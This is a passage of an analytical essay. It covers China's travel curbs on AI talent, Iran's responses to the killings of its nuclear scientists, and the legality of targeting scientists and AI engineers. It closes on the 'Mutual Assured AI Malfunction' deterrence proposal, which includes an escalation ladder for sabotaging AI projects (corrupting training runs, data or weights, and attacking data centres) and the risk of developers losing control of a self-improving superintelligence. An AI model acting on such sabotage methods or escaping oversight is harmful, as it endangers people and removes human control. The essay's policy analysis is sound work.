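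Such rules have applied to senior staff of Chinese state companies for years, but extending them to private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, was new. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, adds that officials choose people for their individual importance as well as their rank or employer. Engineers may therefore not know they are on the list until somebody tells them. The authorities had also barred two founders of Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore, from leaving China during an investigation into the company's sale to Meta. Beijing later ordered Meta to undo the deal.

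The restrictions have since expanded to relatives. Bloomberg reported in September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need approval even for short trips (*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, The Business Times, 2026). It is unclear how many families this affects. A researcher whose family must stay in China has a strong reason to return from a trip, whatever a foreign employer offers.

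Bloomberg's accounts rest on anonymous sources, and the Chinese ministry concerned did not respond to its questions, so the details could be wrong. Separate, public rules have let the government bar citizens from leaving since 15 September 2026 if it considers them a danger to the country's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The rules also cover people who break controls on technology exports, and Pandey (2026), in *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans Over National & Tech Security Concerns*, notes that analysts worry about their broad scope.

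It is too early to know whether the limits keep skills in China. They make it harder for foreign companies to hire people already on the list, but Bloomberg points out that ambitious engineers may respond by moving abroad earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important. The reported reasons for the limits are leaks, theft and recruitment by foreign firms. No one cited in these accounts mentions a fear of physical attack.

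## How Iran responded: secrecy, inspections and reprisals

After each round of killings, Iran arrested alleged spies and guarded its scientists more closely. After the 2020 and 2025 killings, it also reduced what IAEA inspectors could see. Iranian officials presented these steps as consequences of the attacks, and some of them were. But a government can also use a killing as a pretext for steps it already wanted to take, so it matters whether Iran had planned a step before the killing and whether the step helped protect scientists.

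### Arrests and attacks abroad, 2010 to 2012

Iran first responded to the killings by arresting suspected informants, some of whom, such as Maziyar Ebrahimi, were innocent.

Iranian officials at first ruled out revenge abroad. In 2011 Ali Asghar Soltanieh, the country's ambassador to the IAEA, called the killings a crime against humanity but said that Iran "is not going to retaliate". Tobey took this as both a claim of restraint and a reminder that revenge was possible.

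In February 2012, a month after Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan's death, a motorcyclist in New Delhi attached a magnetic bomb to an Israeli embassy car and wounded the wife of a defence attaché. The next day explosives went off in a house that several Iranians were renting in Bangkok. Time magazine reported up to 20 attempted attacks on Israeli diplomatic targets that year. Iran denied involvement.

The New Delhi bomber copied the Tehran assassins' method closely, which strongly suggests revenge for the scientists. The attack also came a day after the fourth anniversary of the death of Imad Mughniyeh, a Hezbollah commander. Hezbollah blamed Israel for his death and had sworn to avenge him. Iran and Hezbollah work together, so the campaign may have been revenge for both. Press accounts credit American pressure for Israel's reported decision in 2013 to stop killing scientists. The attacks might also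 have contributed, though most of them failed.

### The law of December 2020

Five days after Mohsen Fakhrizadeh's death on 27 November 2020, Iran enacted a law that expanded enrichment and threatened to restrict inspections. Much of it was already in a bill before he died. *Iranian Parliament Approves Bill Specifying Increased Uranium Enrichment* (Nuclear Engineering International, 5 November 2020) described a bill that required at least 120 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20% a year from Fordow, an underground plant, and at least 1,000 more advanced centrifuges for Natanz.

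The plan to restrict inspectors seems to be just as old. According to Iran International's *Iran Parliament Threatens Nuclear Escalation After Assassination Of Official*, the motion to stop applying the Additional Protocol went to parliament in early November. The two reports differ on whether parliament had approved the bill by then or only received it. Any vote in early November must have been preliminary, because parliament voted again after the killing.

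Fakhrizadeh's death made parliament move much faster. Two days later, 232 of the 246 members present voted to treat the bill as doubly urgent, which allowed debate to start almost at once. Parliament passed it on 1 December. The Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists that reviews legislation, approved it the next day. According to The Iran Primer, the council gave other governments two months instead of one to lift oil and banking sanctions before Iran restricted inspections.

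President Hassan Rouhani opposed the bill, calling it "detrimental to the process of diplomatic activities", according to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. His spokesmen argued that nuclear policy belonged to the Supreme National Security Council and was outside parliament's powers, according to Iran International's *Government, Parliament Dispute Way Forward Over Nuclear Program*. Rouhani had good reason to wait, because Joe Biden had just won the American presidential election and wanted to rejoin the 2015 agreement. Without the killing, Rouhani might have held up the bill for months, perhaps until he left office the following August. That was much harder in the days after the killing, when parliament was demanding a response.

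The Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law* judged that the killing had probably sped up the law's passage. It also suggested that the attackers may have wanted to provoke a rash reaction that would obstruct Biden's diplomacy. If that was their aim, they partly succeeded. Before the killing, the IAEA had observed no change in Iran's cooperation, and Iran was still applying the Additional Protocol.

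Iran gave the killing a secondary role when it set out its reasons in a note, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Iran wrote that the root cause was the American withdrawal from the 2015 agreement and the return of sanctions. It mentioned Fakhrizadeh's death together with sabotage at Natanz and the failure of European governments to make up for the sanctions.

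Iran had a legal reason to present the matter this way. The 2015 agreement allowed it to stop meeting its commitments if sanctions returned, but a killing by Israel, which was not a party, gave it no such right. Still, the terms of the law support Iran's account. Iran offered to reverse its steps if the other parties honoured the agreement and removed the sanctions, and the conditions that the Arms Control Association described did not concern the safety of scientists.

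Iran started enriching to 20% in January 2021 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, negotiated a temporary arrangement under which some cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings. In June 2022 Iran removed many of the cameras after the agency's board criticised it.

Enrichment to 60% had a different immediate cause, the sabotage on 11 April 2021 that cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. Iran announced two days later that it would enrich to 60%, and Rouhani described this as an answer to the attack. Iran's January note referred to earlier sabotage, an explosion at Natanz in July 2020. The table compares the main steps.

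| Iran's step | Date | What came before it | Part played by the killing of scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment above the limit in the 2015 agreement | July 2019 | US exit and renewed sanctions | None |
| End of all operational limits on enrichment | January 2020 | US exit; American killing of General Qassem Soleimani two days earlier | None |
| Enrichment to 20% | January 2021 | US exit; law of December 2020 | Probably brought it forward |
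| End of Additional Protocol access | February 2021 | US exit; law of December 2020 | Probably brought it forward |
| Enrichment to 60% | April 2021 | Sabotage at Natanz | Indirect at most |
| Suspension of cooperation with the IAEA | July 2025 | Twelve-Day War | One of several causes |

The killing may have indirectly influenced the 60% decision, because Iran had already reached 20% under the law and so had done most of the work needed to reach 60%. But the American exit explains more of the table than any killing does. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in response to sanctions, more than a year before Fakhrizadeh died.

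### The law of 2025

Inspections stopped in June 2025, before Iran passed any law against them. The IAEA halted its work when Israel attacked on 13 June, and at the end of the month it withdrew all its inspectors for their safety. Tabnak, an Iranian news site, gives these details in a condensed Persian version of the agency's report of 13 November 2026.

During the war, parliament passed a bill to suspend cooperation, with 221 of the 223 members present voting in favour. President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it on 2 July. Al-Manar, Hezbollah's television channel, relayed a summary of the conditions from the Iranian news agency Mehr. They include respect for Iran's sovereignty, the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists, and a guarantee of its right to enrich uranium. Iran had been demanding the enrichment guarantee for years, and it would protect nobody from attack. But unlike the 2020 law,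 this one made the protection of scientists a condition, and three weeks earlier Israel had killed nine of them in one wave of strikes. The killings helped cause the law, and the war also gave parliament a chance to press an old demand.

Grossi replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September 2025 he and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites, including those damaged in the war. In practice Iran still let inspectors into some of the undamaged sites, which they had visited by November, according to Radio Farda, an American-funded Persian broadcaster. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding detailed reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges. Iran was using access to its sites to bargain with the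 board, rather than responding to a killing.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency were due to visit it the next day, when the war began. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

### What inspectors could see in late 2026

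Early in 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The IAEA asked to check the material, but Iran refused. It had already told the agency in a letter dated 2 February that continuing threats made normal inspections legally unenforceable and practically impossible. The second war began on 28 February, and the agency stopped its work in Iran again.

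In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum under which Iran would have diluted its enriched uranium on site, supervised by the IAEA, as part of a final agreement. Donald Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July. In September the IAEA's board sent Iran's case to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

In the quarter before mid-November, the agency inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. It lacked the evidence to conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material out of weapons, which is not the same as accusing Iran of diverting any. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes Grossi's proposal of "incremental steps" that would allow inspectors to return.

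On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes their complaint that the IAEA had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half and that Iran had no technical reason to keep inspectors away. Ten days later Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear authority, replied that the IAEA could not demand inspections of sites under threat while refusing to condemn the strikes on them, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

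Eslami's complaint is only partly fair. Grossi had told the board that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter and international law, though he stated this as a general rule. Iran's security objection is stronger. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the pro-government Iranian news agency ABNA, sets out Tehran's argument that the United States can see what inspectors report and could use it to choose new targets.

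This fear is reasonable for the uranium. The United States sits on the agency's board, has bombed Iran repeatedly since June 2025, says it may do so again, and wants to know where the material is. But Iran also kept inspectors out of the Tehran research reactor and a set of laboratories, despite repeated notice of planned visits. It allowed inspectors into Bushehr, so it could evidently arrange safe visits when it wanted to. Iran probably has both motives, and secrecy about the uranium is also one of the few things it can still trade.

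### Executions

Iran also punished people it accused of helping Israel, more severely than before. In August 2025 the judiciary announced that it had executed Roozbeh Vadi, reportedly a nuclear researcher, for passing Mossad information about a scientist whom Israel killed in June. On 3 August 2026 Iran executed Omid Behzad and Pouria Safvat, whom a court had convicted of sending Mossad coordinates and photographs of sites during the two wars. Sio (2026), reporting for the Turkish agency Anadolu, described these as military and security sites, so the case did not obviously involve scientists.

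Israel probably did have informants, and any Iranian government would have looked for them. But Iranian interrogators had already forced a false confession out of Ebrahimi, and outsiders cannot check whether these verdicts also rest on forced confessions. The authorities can also use spying accusations against people they distrust for other reasons.

The executions make it dangerous for a nuclear scientist to talk to any foreigner. IAEA inspectors are not spies, but some members of parliament say they serve as cover for spies. A scientist who answered an inspector's questions frankly could reasonably fear that his own country's security service would hold it against him.

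### Names and interviews

Tobey argued in 2012 that killing scientists would damage inspections, even if it also slowed the weapons programme. To find out what a group of engineers in an office is working on, inspectors need to know who the important people are, what each does and whom they work with, and they need to interview them. They can then check these accounts against each other, against purchase records and against what they find at the sites. Tobey compared this to assembling a mosaic, and thought that inspectors without access to individuals would have less than half the tiles.

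Once somebody starts killing the people on such a list, a government can refuse to hand over their names on the ground that this would put them at risk. Tobey pointed out that inspectors lose the same information whether the government believes this or only wants an excuse. Outsiders also find it harder to condemn the refusal, because the danger is real.

However, Iran obstructed inspectors long before anybody attacked its scientists. It built its first enrichment plant in secret, and the 2003 minutes show the Amad Plan's leaders planning to hide the sensitive work. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2006, almost four years before the first confirmed assassination. By early 2007 it had refused to let the IAEA interview Fakhrizadeh about the Physics Research Centre. Tobey accepted much of this, noting that Iran's enrichment had covert origins and that Iran had long defied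 the IAEA's board and the Security Council.

More recent events also support the reply. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel's first strikes, the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had repeatedly failed since 2019 to explain undeclared nuclear material at several places. Those failures began the year before Fakhrizadeh was killed, so his death cannot explain them.

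The 2015 agreement is further evidence against Tobey's prediction that the killings would harden Iran's position in negotiations. Iran signed an interim agreement less than two years after Ahmadi Roshan's death, and in 2015 it again accepted the Additional Protocol, along with unusually close monitoring. Despite the killings, it was willing to admit inspectors when it received enough in return. Interviews remained contentious even then, and the agency apparently never questioned Fakhrizadeh before he died.

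Up to 2020, the killings probably did little to reduce what inspectors learned, because Iran was already withholding the most important names and interviews. But the killings made Iran's refusals easier to defend. Abbasi-Davani used the deaths this way in 2011, when he accused the IAEA of helping to prepare the killings.

Tobey's argument has become stronger since June 2025. Israel said that it had killed scientists because of what they knew, so any Iranian whom inspectors identified as an expert in explosives or neutron physics would now have good reason to fear for his life. His name could leak without any inspector betraying him, because the IAEA reports to many governments. In 2011, diplomats gave Asghar Hashemitabar's name to a news agency after Iran had mentioned him to the IAEA.

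The killings have also removed witnesses, which Tobey did not discuss. In February 2019 inspectors took samples at an undeclared site and found uranium particles that the agency dates to before 2003. Explaining the particles would probably require people who worked on the Amad Plan, and Israel has since killed many of its senior staff. Iran was not letting them speak, but a future Iranian government might have. Documents could answer some of the agency's questions, as the archive has, but nobody can now ask the people who wrote them what they meant or left out.

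### Whether to build a bomb

Iran's government says it has not decided to make nuclear weapons, which would be the most serious response. In an interview published on 21 November 2026, Araghchi said that Iran's nuclear doctrine had not changed, though he called the subject "broad, serious" and acknowledged that it had supporters and opponents inside the country. AFP's *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine* (2026) adds that both countries oppose a change. Ali Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who succeeded him as supreme leader in March, has not issued a ruling overturning his father's ban.

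Other Iranian institutions now openly argue for changing the doctrine. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, has called for a review of it and for Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, describing this as a "necessity", according to Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice*, a Romanian report that draws on Euronews. Members of parliament have registered at least ten bills to leave the treaty. One member claimed that crowds who used to chant for the right to nuclear energy now chant for the right to a nuclear warhead. On 23 November the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, as saying that parliament could pass such a law very quickly if the leadership decided to leave.

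Leaving the treaty would take three months under its rules and would end the inspectors' legal right to check Iran's uranium. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, has said that leaving is possible but that Iran has made no final decision. The threat alone gives Iran some leverage, so the public debate may be partly meant for foreign audiences.

Supporters of a bomb mostly argue that it would deter American and Israeli attacks, and that membership of the treaty has not protected Iran. Their case rests on two wars, the bombing of nuclear sites and the threat of more strikes. The deaths of scientists are part of that experience but do not seem to be the main argument, and the killings of 2010 to 2020, which were far fewer, did not produce a comparable public campaign to leave the treaty. One member of parliament complained that the treaty had given Iran's enemies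 a way to infiltrate the country, and that visits by Grossi and other delegations had done great damage. Abbasi-Davani made a similar complaint to the IAEA in 2011.

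## Whether killing a scientist is lawful

In 2011 an Iranian ambassador called the killing of his country's scientists a crime against humanity. Israel says its June 2025 operation, in which it killed many more, complied with international law. The rules that apply depend mainly on whether the two states were in an armed conflict at the time.

Human rights law protects everyone, in peace and in war. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies only once states are fighting. It lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers who threaten nobody at that moment, but forbids them to attack civilians. In wartime it also largely determines which killings violate human rights. The UN Charter separately governs whether a state may use force. The same rules on targets bind both sides, even if one started the war illegally.

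### Killings in peacetime

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, forbids states to deprive anyone of life arbitrarily. Agnès Callamard, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, explained this standard on Twitter after an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani in January 2020. She wrote that a state may intentionally use lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect against an imminent threat to life, and that a person's past involvement in attacks is not enough to justify killing them.

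On the day Fakhrizadeh died in November 2020, Callamard called his death a murder. According to a letter to the UN secretary-general from the Islamic Human Rights Commission (2020), she added that many questions remained and that nobody had claimed responsibility. But she said that a targeted killing abroad, outside an armed conflict, violates both human rights law and the UN Charter. Israel National News also quotes her as saying that states fail in their duty to protect life if they do not take reasonable steps to settle disputes peacefully. The EU and former CIA director John Brennan both called the killing a criminal act, according to The Algemeiner's *Is Killing Iran’s Nuclear Scientists a War Crime?* (2020).

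The attacking state could reply that the Covenant does not bind it abroad, since the treaty protects people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Henning Büttner, a German legal scholar, examined this defence in Völkerrechtsblog's *One man's martyr is another man's malignant nuclear missile designer*. The European Court of Human Rights has read "jurisdiction" narrowly, so under its older case law, shooting someone with a remote-controlled gun would probably not bring him within the state's jurisdiction. But the High Court in London reasoned that killing someone is the ultimate form of physical control over him. In 2018 the UN committee that monitors the Covenant also suggested that a state owes duties to people whose right to life it foreseeably affects. Büttner prefers this broader reading and concludes that Fakhrizadeh's killing was probably arbitrary, because even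 if he led a weapons project, nothing indicated that a weapon was nearly finished.

Israel and Iran were in an armed conflict by the evening of 13 June 2025, but it is less clear which law covered the opening wave of strikes, which killed the first nine scientists. Some scholars think that a first blow starts an armed conflict but is not itself subject to the law of armed conflict. Marten Zwanenburg, a professor of military law in Amsterdam, finds it more convincing that the law does cover the first blow, in the Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025). Israel says that the conflict had already lasted for years. The two countries exchanged fire in October 2024, but Zwanenburg doubts that a conflict continued through the following months, when neither attacked the other.

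### The test for civilians

In an armed conflict, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. This rule comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Israel, Iran and the United States never joined the protocol, but most lawyers consider the rule binding on all states by custom. The United States disputes that the whole provision is binding in this way.

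No treaty defines direct participation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held expert meetings on the subject over five years, but the experts could not agree on several points. In 2009 it published its own interpretation, *Direct Participation in Hostilities*. States do not have to follow it, but courts and military lawyers take it seriously. An act must meet three conditions to count:

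- **Threshold of harm.** The act must be likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects. The harm need not actually happen.
- **Direct causation.** The harm must follow in a single causal step, or the act must be an integral part of a specific military operation that causes it. Planting a roadside bomb qualifies, but assembling one in a workshop does not.
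- **Link to the conflict.** The purpose of the act must be to support one side against the other. Stealing army equipment to sell it would fail this condition, even if the army suffers.

A weapons designer might meet the threshold of harm, because even an unused nuclear weapon would limit what an enemy dared to do. If he works in a weapons programme, his work is also linked to the conflict. But he does not meet the causation requirement, because the ICRC treats weapons research, design and production as building up a state's capacity to do harm rather than directly causing harm. He would keep his protection from attack unless his work was an integral part of a particular operation.

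According to a footnote in the guidance, some participants in the expert meetings questioned whether this protection could hold in extreme cases, where one civilian's expertise was of "very exceptional and potentially decisive value". They had in mind the nuclear experts of the Second World War.

A university professor who teaches reactor physics and publishes his results has a much stronger claim to protection. General research that might be useful for a bomb is not linked closely enough to the conflict, even if a weapons programme later uses it. What the professor did 20 years ago also matters little, because the ICRC specifically rejects treating a civilian as a permanent target on the grounds that he took part in hostilities before and might do so again. The test concerns acts, so knowledge alone, which Israel's military gave as its reason in June 2025, would not meet it.

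The test is unnecessary for a uniformed officer. In an armed conflict, an enemy may attack a member of the armed forces at any time, whatever his duties, unless he has surrendered or is wounded or captured. The Revolutionary Guards are part of Iran's armed forces, so in a war Fakhrizadeh, as one of their generals, would have been a lawful target even while teaching a class. But Callamard and Büttner both treated November 2020 as peacetime, when his rank did not make it lawful to kill him. SPND employees are a harder case, because working for a defence ministry does not make a civilian a member of the armed forces. He becomes one only if the state incorporates him into its forces, formally or by giving him a continuing combat role.

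### The dispute over 2025 and 2026

Israel's foreign ministry set out its legal case in *Operation "Rising Lion"* (2026). It says some of the scientists were military scientists, whom Israel could attack because they belonged to the armed forces. It classes the others, who worked for SPND on developing and assembling nuclear weapons, as direct participants in hostilities. It says all the scientists in this second group had exceptional, necessary expertise and were actively using it to achieve a pivotal effect on the outcome of the conflict. This wording closely follows the ICRC's footnote. The claim that they were actively using their knowledge also fills the main gap in the military's announcement of June 2025.

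*Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2025) gives the fullest argument that some weapons scientists are lawful targets. Michael Schmitt, who wrote it, is a law professor at the US Military Academy and took part in the ICRC meetings. He accepts the three conditions but rejects the requirement of a single causal step. In Iraq and Afghanistan, roadside bombs were causing more coalition casualties than any other weapon, and he and other experts with military experience thought it absurd that soldiers could not attack the people who assembled them. In his view, civilians participate directly in hostilities if their work is indispensable to the use of force against the enemy. He adds that a broad rule encourages civilians to stay away from the fighting.

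Schmitt also cites a rule of thumb that his late colleague Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, proposed in 1989. Under this rule, a person may be a lawful target if his government exempts him from military service because he is more valuable in his civilian job. Parks's main example was a scientist in a key position in a vital weapons programme. Schmitt leaned towards finding the strikes lawful, but said he lacked the facts about how advanced Iran's programme was and what each man was doing.

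Zwanenburg published the opposite view a day later. According to the record of the 2006 expert meeting, several participants insisted that there had been a consensus since the Second World War that neither armaments workers nor nuclear weapons experts were direct participants, however valuable their work. Zwanenburg also doubts that any individual scientist today matters as much as Robert Oppenheimer did. He concludes that the killings seem to have violated the law. Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025), go further, calling any deliberate attack on the scientists a war crime. They distinguish Fakhrizadeh, whom they regard as a member of the armed forces or something similar, from the men killed in 2025. In a Persian-language article, Shahram Zarneshan calls Israel's reading of direct participation broad and unilateral. He notes that the IAEA had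 repeatedly said it had no conclusive evidence that Iran was diverting nuclear material to military use.

The critics have the better case on the public evidence. Even if the law allows an exception for a uniquely important expert, Israel would have to show that each man qualified. It killed 11 people whose skills overlapped, including six with expertise in explosives. The more of them it had to kill to set the programme back, the harder it is to argue that any one of them was decisive. For four of them, the public evidence of weapons work comes only from unnamed officials, and the ICRC says that attackers must presume civilian status when in doubt. Israel may have intelligence that changes this assessment for some of the men, and any who held military posts were lawful targets anyway.

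Nobody disputes that the law of armed conflict applied to the 2026 war, so the remaining question is each person's status. Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a primer published that March by Schmitt and two colleagues, says that former leaders, even those who once served in the armed forces, are lawful targets only if they take part in the current hostilities. This could matter for Reza Mozaffari-Nia, because Israel and the State Department disagreed about whether he still led SPND. If he was a civilian, his legal protection could depend on which of them was right, and then on what he was doing.

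A UN fact-finding mission on Iran said it was "appalled" that strikes had killed dozens of Iranian officials. The New Arab's *UN Iran probe condemns US-Israeli targeted killing of officials* quotes the mission's view that extrajudicial killing is wrong even if some of the dead had committed crimes. The mission was right that guilt does not make a person a lawful target, but the military commanders among the dead were lawful targets because of their positions.

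### Families and neighbours

If a scientist keeps his protection as a civilian, a deliberate attack on him is illegal even if nobody else is hurt. If he is a lawful target, the rule of proportionality still forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as choosing a time or place at which fewer civilians would die.

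Seddighi Saber, who headed a group at SPND, is the clearest example. The strike that killed him on 24 June 2025 also killed members of his family. A local official counted nine deaths, and Iranian media later reported that 12 family members had died. An Israeli attack had killed his 17-year-old son earlier that month, so Israel's planners had good reason to expect that another attack on him could kill relatives.

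The legal test uses the number of deaths the planners expected, not the final number, and Israel's estimate is not public. The military advantage is also disputed. A ceasefire was about to take hold, so his death could hardly affect the remaining fighting. Israel could answer that it was preventing a nuclear weapon, which might be worth much more than any battlefield gain. But the further in the future that benefit lies, the harder it is to call it concrete and direct.

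The location of an attack also matters. Under the ICRC's reading, a civilian who participates directly in hostilities is a target only while doing so, which would protect even a bomb designer at a relative's house. Schmitt and other experts with military experience rejected that limit for people who assemble roadside bombs. Parks defended attacks on key scientists partly because scientists should not endanger ordinary civilians by working among them, but an air strike on a family home also endangers ordinary civilians.

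The same issue arises for people who were not on Israel's list. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *Israel Targets Iranian Nuclear Scientists Along With Their Families* (2025) that an attack killed Mostafa Sadati Armaki and his family, including three children aged 5, 8 and 15. Israel has not claimed to have killed him deliberately. If it was aiming at something else nearby, all of the deaths count as incidental harm. If it was aiming at him, it would need evidence that he was a lawful target.

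### Whether the states could use force at all

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves against an armed attack. Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an imminent attack. The traditional standard dates from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires the need to act to be "instant, overwhelming", with no choice of means and no time to deliberate. Far fewer lawyers accept preventive force against a danger that might arise later, such as a weapon that a rival has not yet built.

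A nuclear programme is the hardest case for this standard, because a state that waits until an attack is imminent may have waited too long. Israel's deputy attorney-general, Gilad Noam, told the Security Council that June 2025 was the "last window of opportunity" and that Israel had acted as a last resort, according to The Jerusalem Post. Schmitt thought that the nuclear programme gave Israel its best legal argument. But an essay on Just Security rejects any right to preventive self-defence and cites Marko Milanovic, another international lawyer, who thinks the attack was almost certainly illegal. Büttner argued in 2020 that even if Iran had a bomb, that alone would not justify attacking it. In 1981 the Security Council condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's reactor, which Israel had also justified as self-defence against a future weapon.

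Israel's other argument is that it needed no new justification because the operation was part of a conflict that had lasted for years. The same essay, also published by the Israel Democracy Institute, describes this as a possible reading of the military's first statement, which did not mention self-defence. The argument would remove much of the Charter's protection, because any two states that had once exchanged fire, or fought through allied groups, could resume bombing each other without showing that an attack was imminent.

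The legal case for the 2026 war was weaker still. Brincat and Naranjo Cáceres (2026) point out in *Neither preemptive nor legal* that the United States and Iran had held talks in Geneva two days before the war and agreed to continue them. American intelligence reportedly thought Iran would need three years to build a weapon. According to Middle East Eye, more than 100 legal experts in the United States signed a letter calling the war a clear violation of the UN Charter.

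The killings of 2010 to 2020 raise the same question on a smaller scale. Some lawyers think killing a single person falls below the level of force the Charter forbids. Büttner disagrees in Fakhrizadeh's case, because the attackers were trying to change Iran's policy by armed force. But he thinks one death is probably not an "armed attack", in which case Iran could not lawfully have responded with force. Retaliatory killings would have been illegal in any case.

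### Employees of an AI company

In peacetime, human rights law protects an engineer who trains general-purpose AI models for a company with no military contract, just as it protected Fakhrizadeh. Her work poses no imminent threat to anyone's life, even if a foreign government believes it will one day give its rival a decisive advantage. She would also keep her protection in a war, because training a commercial model builds general capacity and is not meant to help one army against another. She would probably remain protected even on Schmitt's broader approach, under which scientists lose protection only if their research is carried out to produce or use a weapon.

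A military contract makes no difference in peacetime. In war it matters, but less than what the employee does. The ICRC applies the same test to contractors as to any other civilian, and its examples include computer specialists who operate drones. The table applies the ICRC's reading, and the broader one of Schmitt and Parks, to four kinds of work during a war.

| Work under the contract | ICRC's reading | Broader reading |
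|---|---|---|
| Adapting an office assistant for defence ministry staff | Protected | Protected |
| Designing software to select targets in future operations | Protected, like other weapons design | Possibly a lawful target, if the work is critical to the war |
| Analysing intelligence for a particular strike and sending the results to the attacking unit | Lawful target while doing this | Lawful target |
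| Operating an armed drone by remote control | Lawful target while doing this | Lawful target |

AI work could blur the line between supplying a weapon and using it. A munitions factory loses control of its shells once they ship, but an AI company may run its model on its own computers and update it every day. Suppose an engineer fixes a fault overnight so that the army can select targets for a strike the next morning. She resembles a factory worker if she is maintaining the system in general, but she is probably taking a direct part in hostilities if she is helping troops carry out that particular strike. An attacker would struggle to tell which she was doing, so the presumption of civilian status should protect her. An employee who did not know that the military was using her work would also remain protected.

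Most employees would be in more danger from attacks on buildings than from attacks aimed at them personally. A data centre that processes targets for an army could become a military objective, and the civilians inside would then matter only in judging whether an attack was proportionate. But a company does not become a military objective merely because of its nationality or importance to the economy. Human Rights Watch's *Middle East Conflict* (2026) criticised Iranian officials for claiming during the war that all of a country's companies are military objectives, since the law presumes that they are civilian.

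## The proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage

A foreign government might attack a commercial AI project if it feared what the company was about to build. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed using the threat of such attacks to keep states from racing ahead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. The paper calls the approach Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a reference to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it in return.

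### Why a rival would feel threatened

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. A state that alone controlled such a system might quickly develop weapons its rivals could not match. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give missile defences, drones and cyberweapons as examples in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, but they expect the larger advantage to come from inventing each new weapon sooner than anyone else. The state might even be able to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. It could promise to use the system only for peaceful purposes, but Russia, for example, would not trust such a promise from the United States.

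The project's developers could also lose control of a superintelligent system, which would endanger every country, including the developers' allies. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whether its developers succeed or lose control.

Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers. Each generation could then design a better one at machine speed. A country a few months ahead might gain a lead that nobody could close, while people had less and less oversight of the systems.

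AI may not give any country total dominance. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI might keep improving gradually, so that no country gets far ahead. They estimated at the time that China was about six months behind the United States. China could also steal an American model, and nuclear powers could probably protect enough weapons to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of months would be enough if AI began to improve itself recursively, and that governments can't base their security on the hope that it won't. This is a fair point about what governments fear, and deterrence depends on those fears. But a government that believed it could copy the leader's work would have less reason to risk a war over it.

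### The escalation ladder

Under the proposal, a state first spies on a rival's AI project to learn what to disrupt, then turns to covert sabotage. Hackers could degrade a training run, the long computation that produces a model, so that the finished system performs poorly. Insiders could tamper with the training data or with the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. If covert methods fail, the state can openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or on the power plants that supply it. It can then attack data centres physically, with missiles or by other means. The last step is wider hostilities, which threaten things unrelated to AI.

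*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why a state might escalate in this order. Milder attacks give the other side a chance to back down. They also show the attacker whether harsher ones are necessary.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the conditions for this kind of deterrence already exist. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chains for advanced chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. On this view, states will sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and the proposal is meant to make their behaviour more predictable. The authors suggest several measures:

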